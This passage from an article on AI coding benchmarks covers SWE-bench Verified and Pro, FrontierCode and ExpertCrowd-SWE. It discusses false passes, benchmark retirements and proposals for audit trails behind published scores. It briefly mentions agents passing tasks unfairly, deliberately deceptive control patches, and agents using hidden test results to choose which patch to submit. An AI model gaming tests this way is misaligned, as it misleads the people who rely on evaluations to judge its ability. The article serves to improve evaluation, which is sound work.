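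Wu and colleagues point out that new tasks can still have weak tests, and that a drop in scores from an old benchmark to a new one doesn't measure memorisation, because the tasks have changed as well.

### Where Verified and Pro stand at the end of 2026

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026, eighteen months after introducing it. In July, OpenAI retracted its advice to use SWE-bench Pro instead. It didn't name a replacement, but said it hoped experienced developers would build new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

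Epoch AI still labelled Verified "Flawed" in mid-November 2026. Artificial Analysis had removed Pro from its index of coding agents in June because of the copied solutions, and replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE. The switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

Developers kept using the old benchmarks for a while. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported 95.0% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A score of 95.0% on 500 tasks leaves 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty. At this level, the score is a very poor measure of how good the model is.

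Anthropic also cited Cognition's FrontierCode, where the same model scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder. That is far below its 80.3% on Pro, but the benchmarks differ in tasks, requirements and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure how many of its passes on Pro were wrong.

Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) on October 27, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The new tasks are larger and have 43% more criteria that a patch must meet to score anything, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from harder work and how much from stricter grading.

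Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* takes its coding result from the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. The article doesn't mention Verified or Pro.

Companies also report results on benchmarks that nobody else can see. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without explaining what the tasks were or how it had checked them. Outsiders can't estimate *f* or *g* for such a score.

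Of the new benchmarks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* most directly addresses false passes and false rejections. Engineers wrote its tasks and graders for the benchmark, and nearly half of the tasks come with control patches that test for both errors. Some of these patches are alternative solutions, while others are lazy or deliberately deceptive, and the grader must classify each one correctly before release. The remaining tasks have only the basic checks, which require the reference solution to score 1 and an unchanged project to score 0.

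The correction formula doesn't apply to scores on FrontierCode or *ExpertCrowd-SWE* because both give partial credit, so Opus 5.5's 67.3% is not the share of tasks it solved. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott selected tasks that were difficult for current models, so the scores don't measure how models would do on a typical day's work.

### What a published score should come with

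Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the benchmark. Readers can't compute that second score from OpenAI's two audits, because the company published totals but not labels for each task. For example, a model that solves 80.3% of Pro fails 144 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, its score on the other 531 could range from 73% (if all 144 failures are among them) to 100% (if none are).

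If an audit checks only failures, scores on the cleaner subset go up but still count tasks that agents passed unfairly. The audit should also check a random sample of passes.

Wu and colleagues propose recording the evidence behind every verdict under five headings. Turned into questions about a score, with the answers for a typical result on Verified, they are:

| Part of the record | What to ask | Typical answer for SWE-bench Verified |
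|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of the tests | Who wrote the tests, and when? What did the agent see of them or their results? Could the model have trained on them? | Project developers wrote them for their own fix. The agent doesn't see them, but they are public. |
| Behaviour covered | Which inputs and existing features do the tests check? | The reported problem, often with one example, and older tests from the same files. |
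| Source of expected results | Do they come from the issue, the reference patch, a language model or a person? | The developers' tests, checked against the reference patch. |
| Integrity of the run | Which tasks, tests and software versions ran? What happened to skipped tests, timeouts and errors? | It varies between developers. |
| Judgement of disputed patches | Who reviewed them, by what rule, and how many stayed uncertain? | Nobody reviews them. The harness's verdict is final. |

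If an agent makes ten attempts and uses the hidden test results to choose which patch to submit, the tests no longer provide an independent check. Wu and colleagues count such tests as visible even if the agent never reads their code. Anyone reporting a score should therefore also give the number of attempts and explain how the agent chose between them.

The source of the expected results matters because reference patches have faults too. Cognition's reviewers changed the developers' solution in 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, and in one case an automated check found a security hole in it. FrontierCode also has criteria that the agent is expected to infer, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. Such a criterion is reasonable if a competent developer would meet it unasked, but too strict if the requirement can't be inferred, so readers need to see the criteria to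 judge the score.

A solve rate depends on both the model and the setup used to test it, and differences in setup are easy to overlook. Epoch AI runs 484 of Verified's 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out these few tasks usually has little effect. Epoch AI calculated that omitting its 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The software around the model can matter much more. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its software in February 2026, along with the environments and the limits on how much text a model could process.

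It is useful to publish how many disputed patches were judged correct, incorrect and uncertain, as Wang and colleagues did. Readers can then calculate *f* under different assumptions, whereas a single percentage doesn't show which assumptions were made.

Wu and colleagues don't combine the five parts into a grade, because strong evidence on one doesn't make up for weak evidence on another. For example, a careful review of disputed patches helps little if the harness parsed the log incorrectly. They haven't yet tested whether different people would fill in the record the same way, or whether it leads to better decisions. Reporting could certainly be better, though, since Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found shortcomings in how all ten reported their results.
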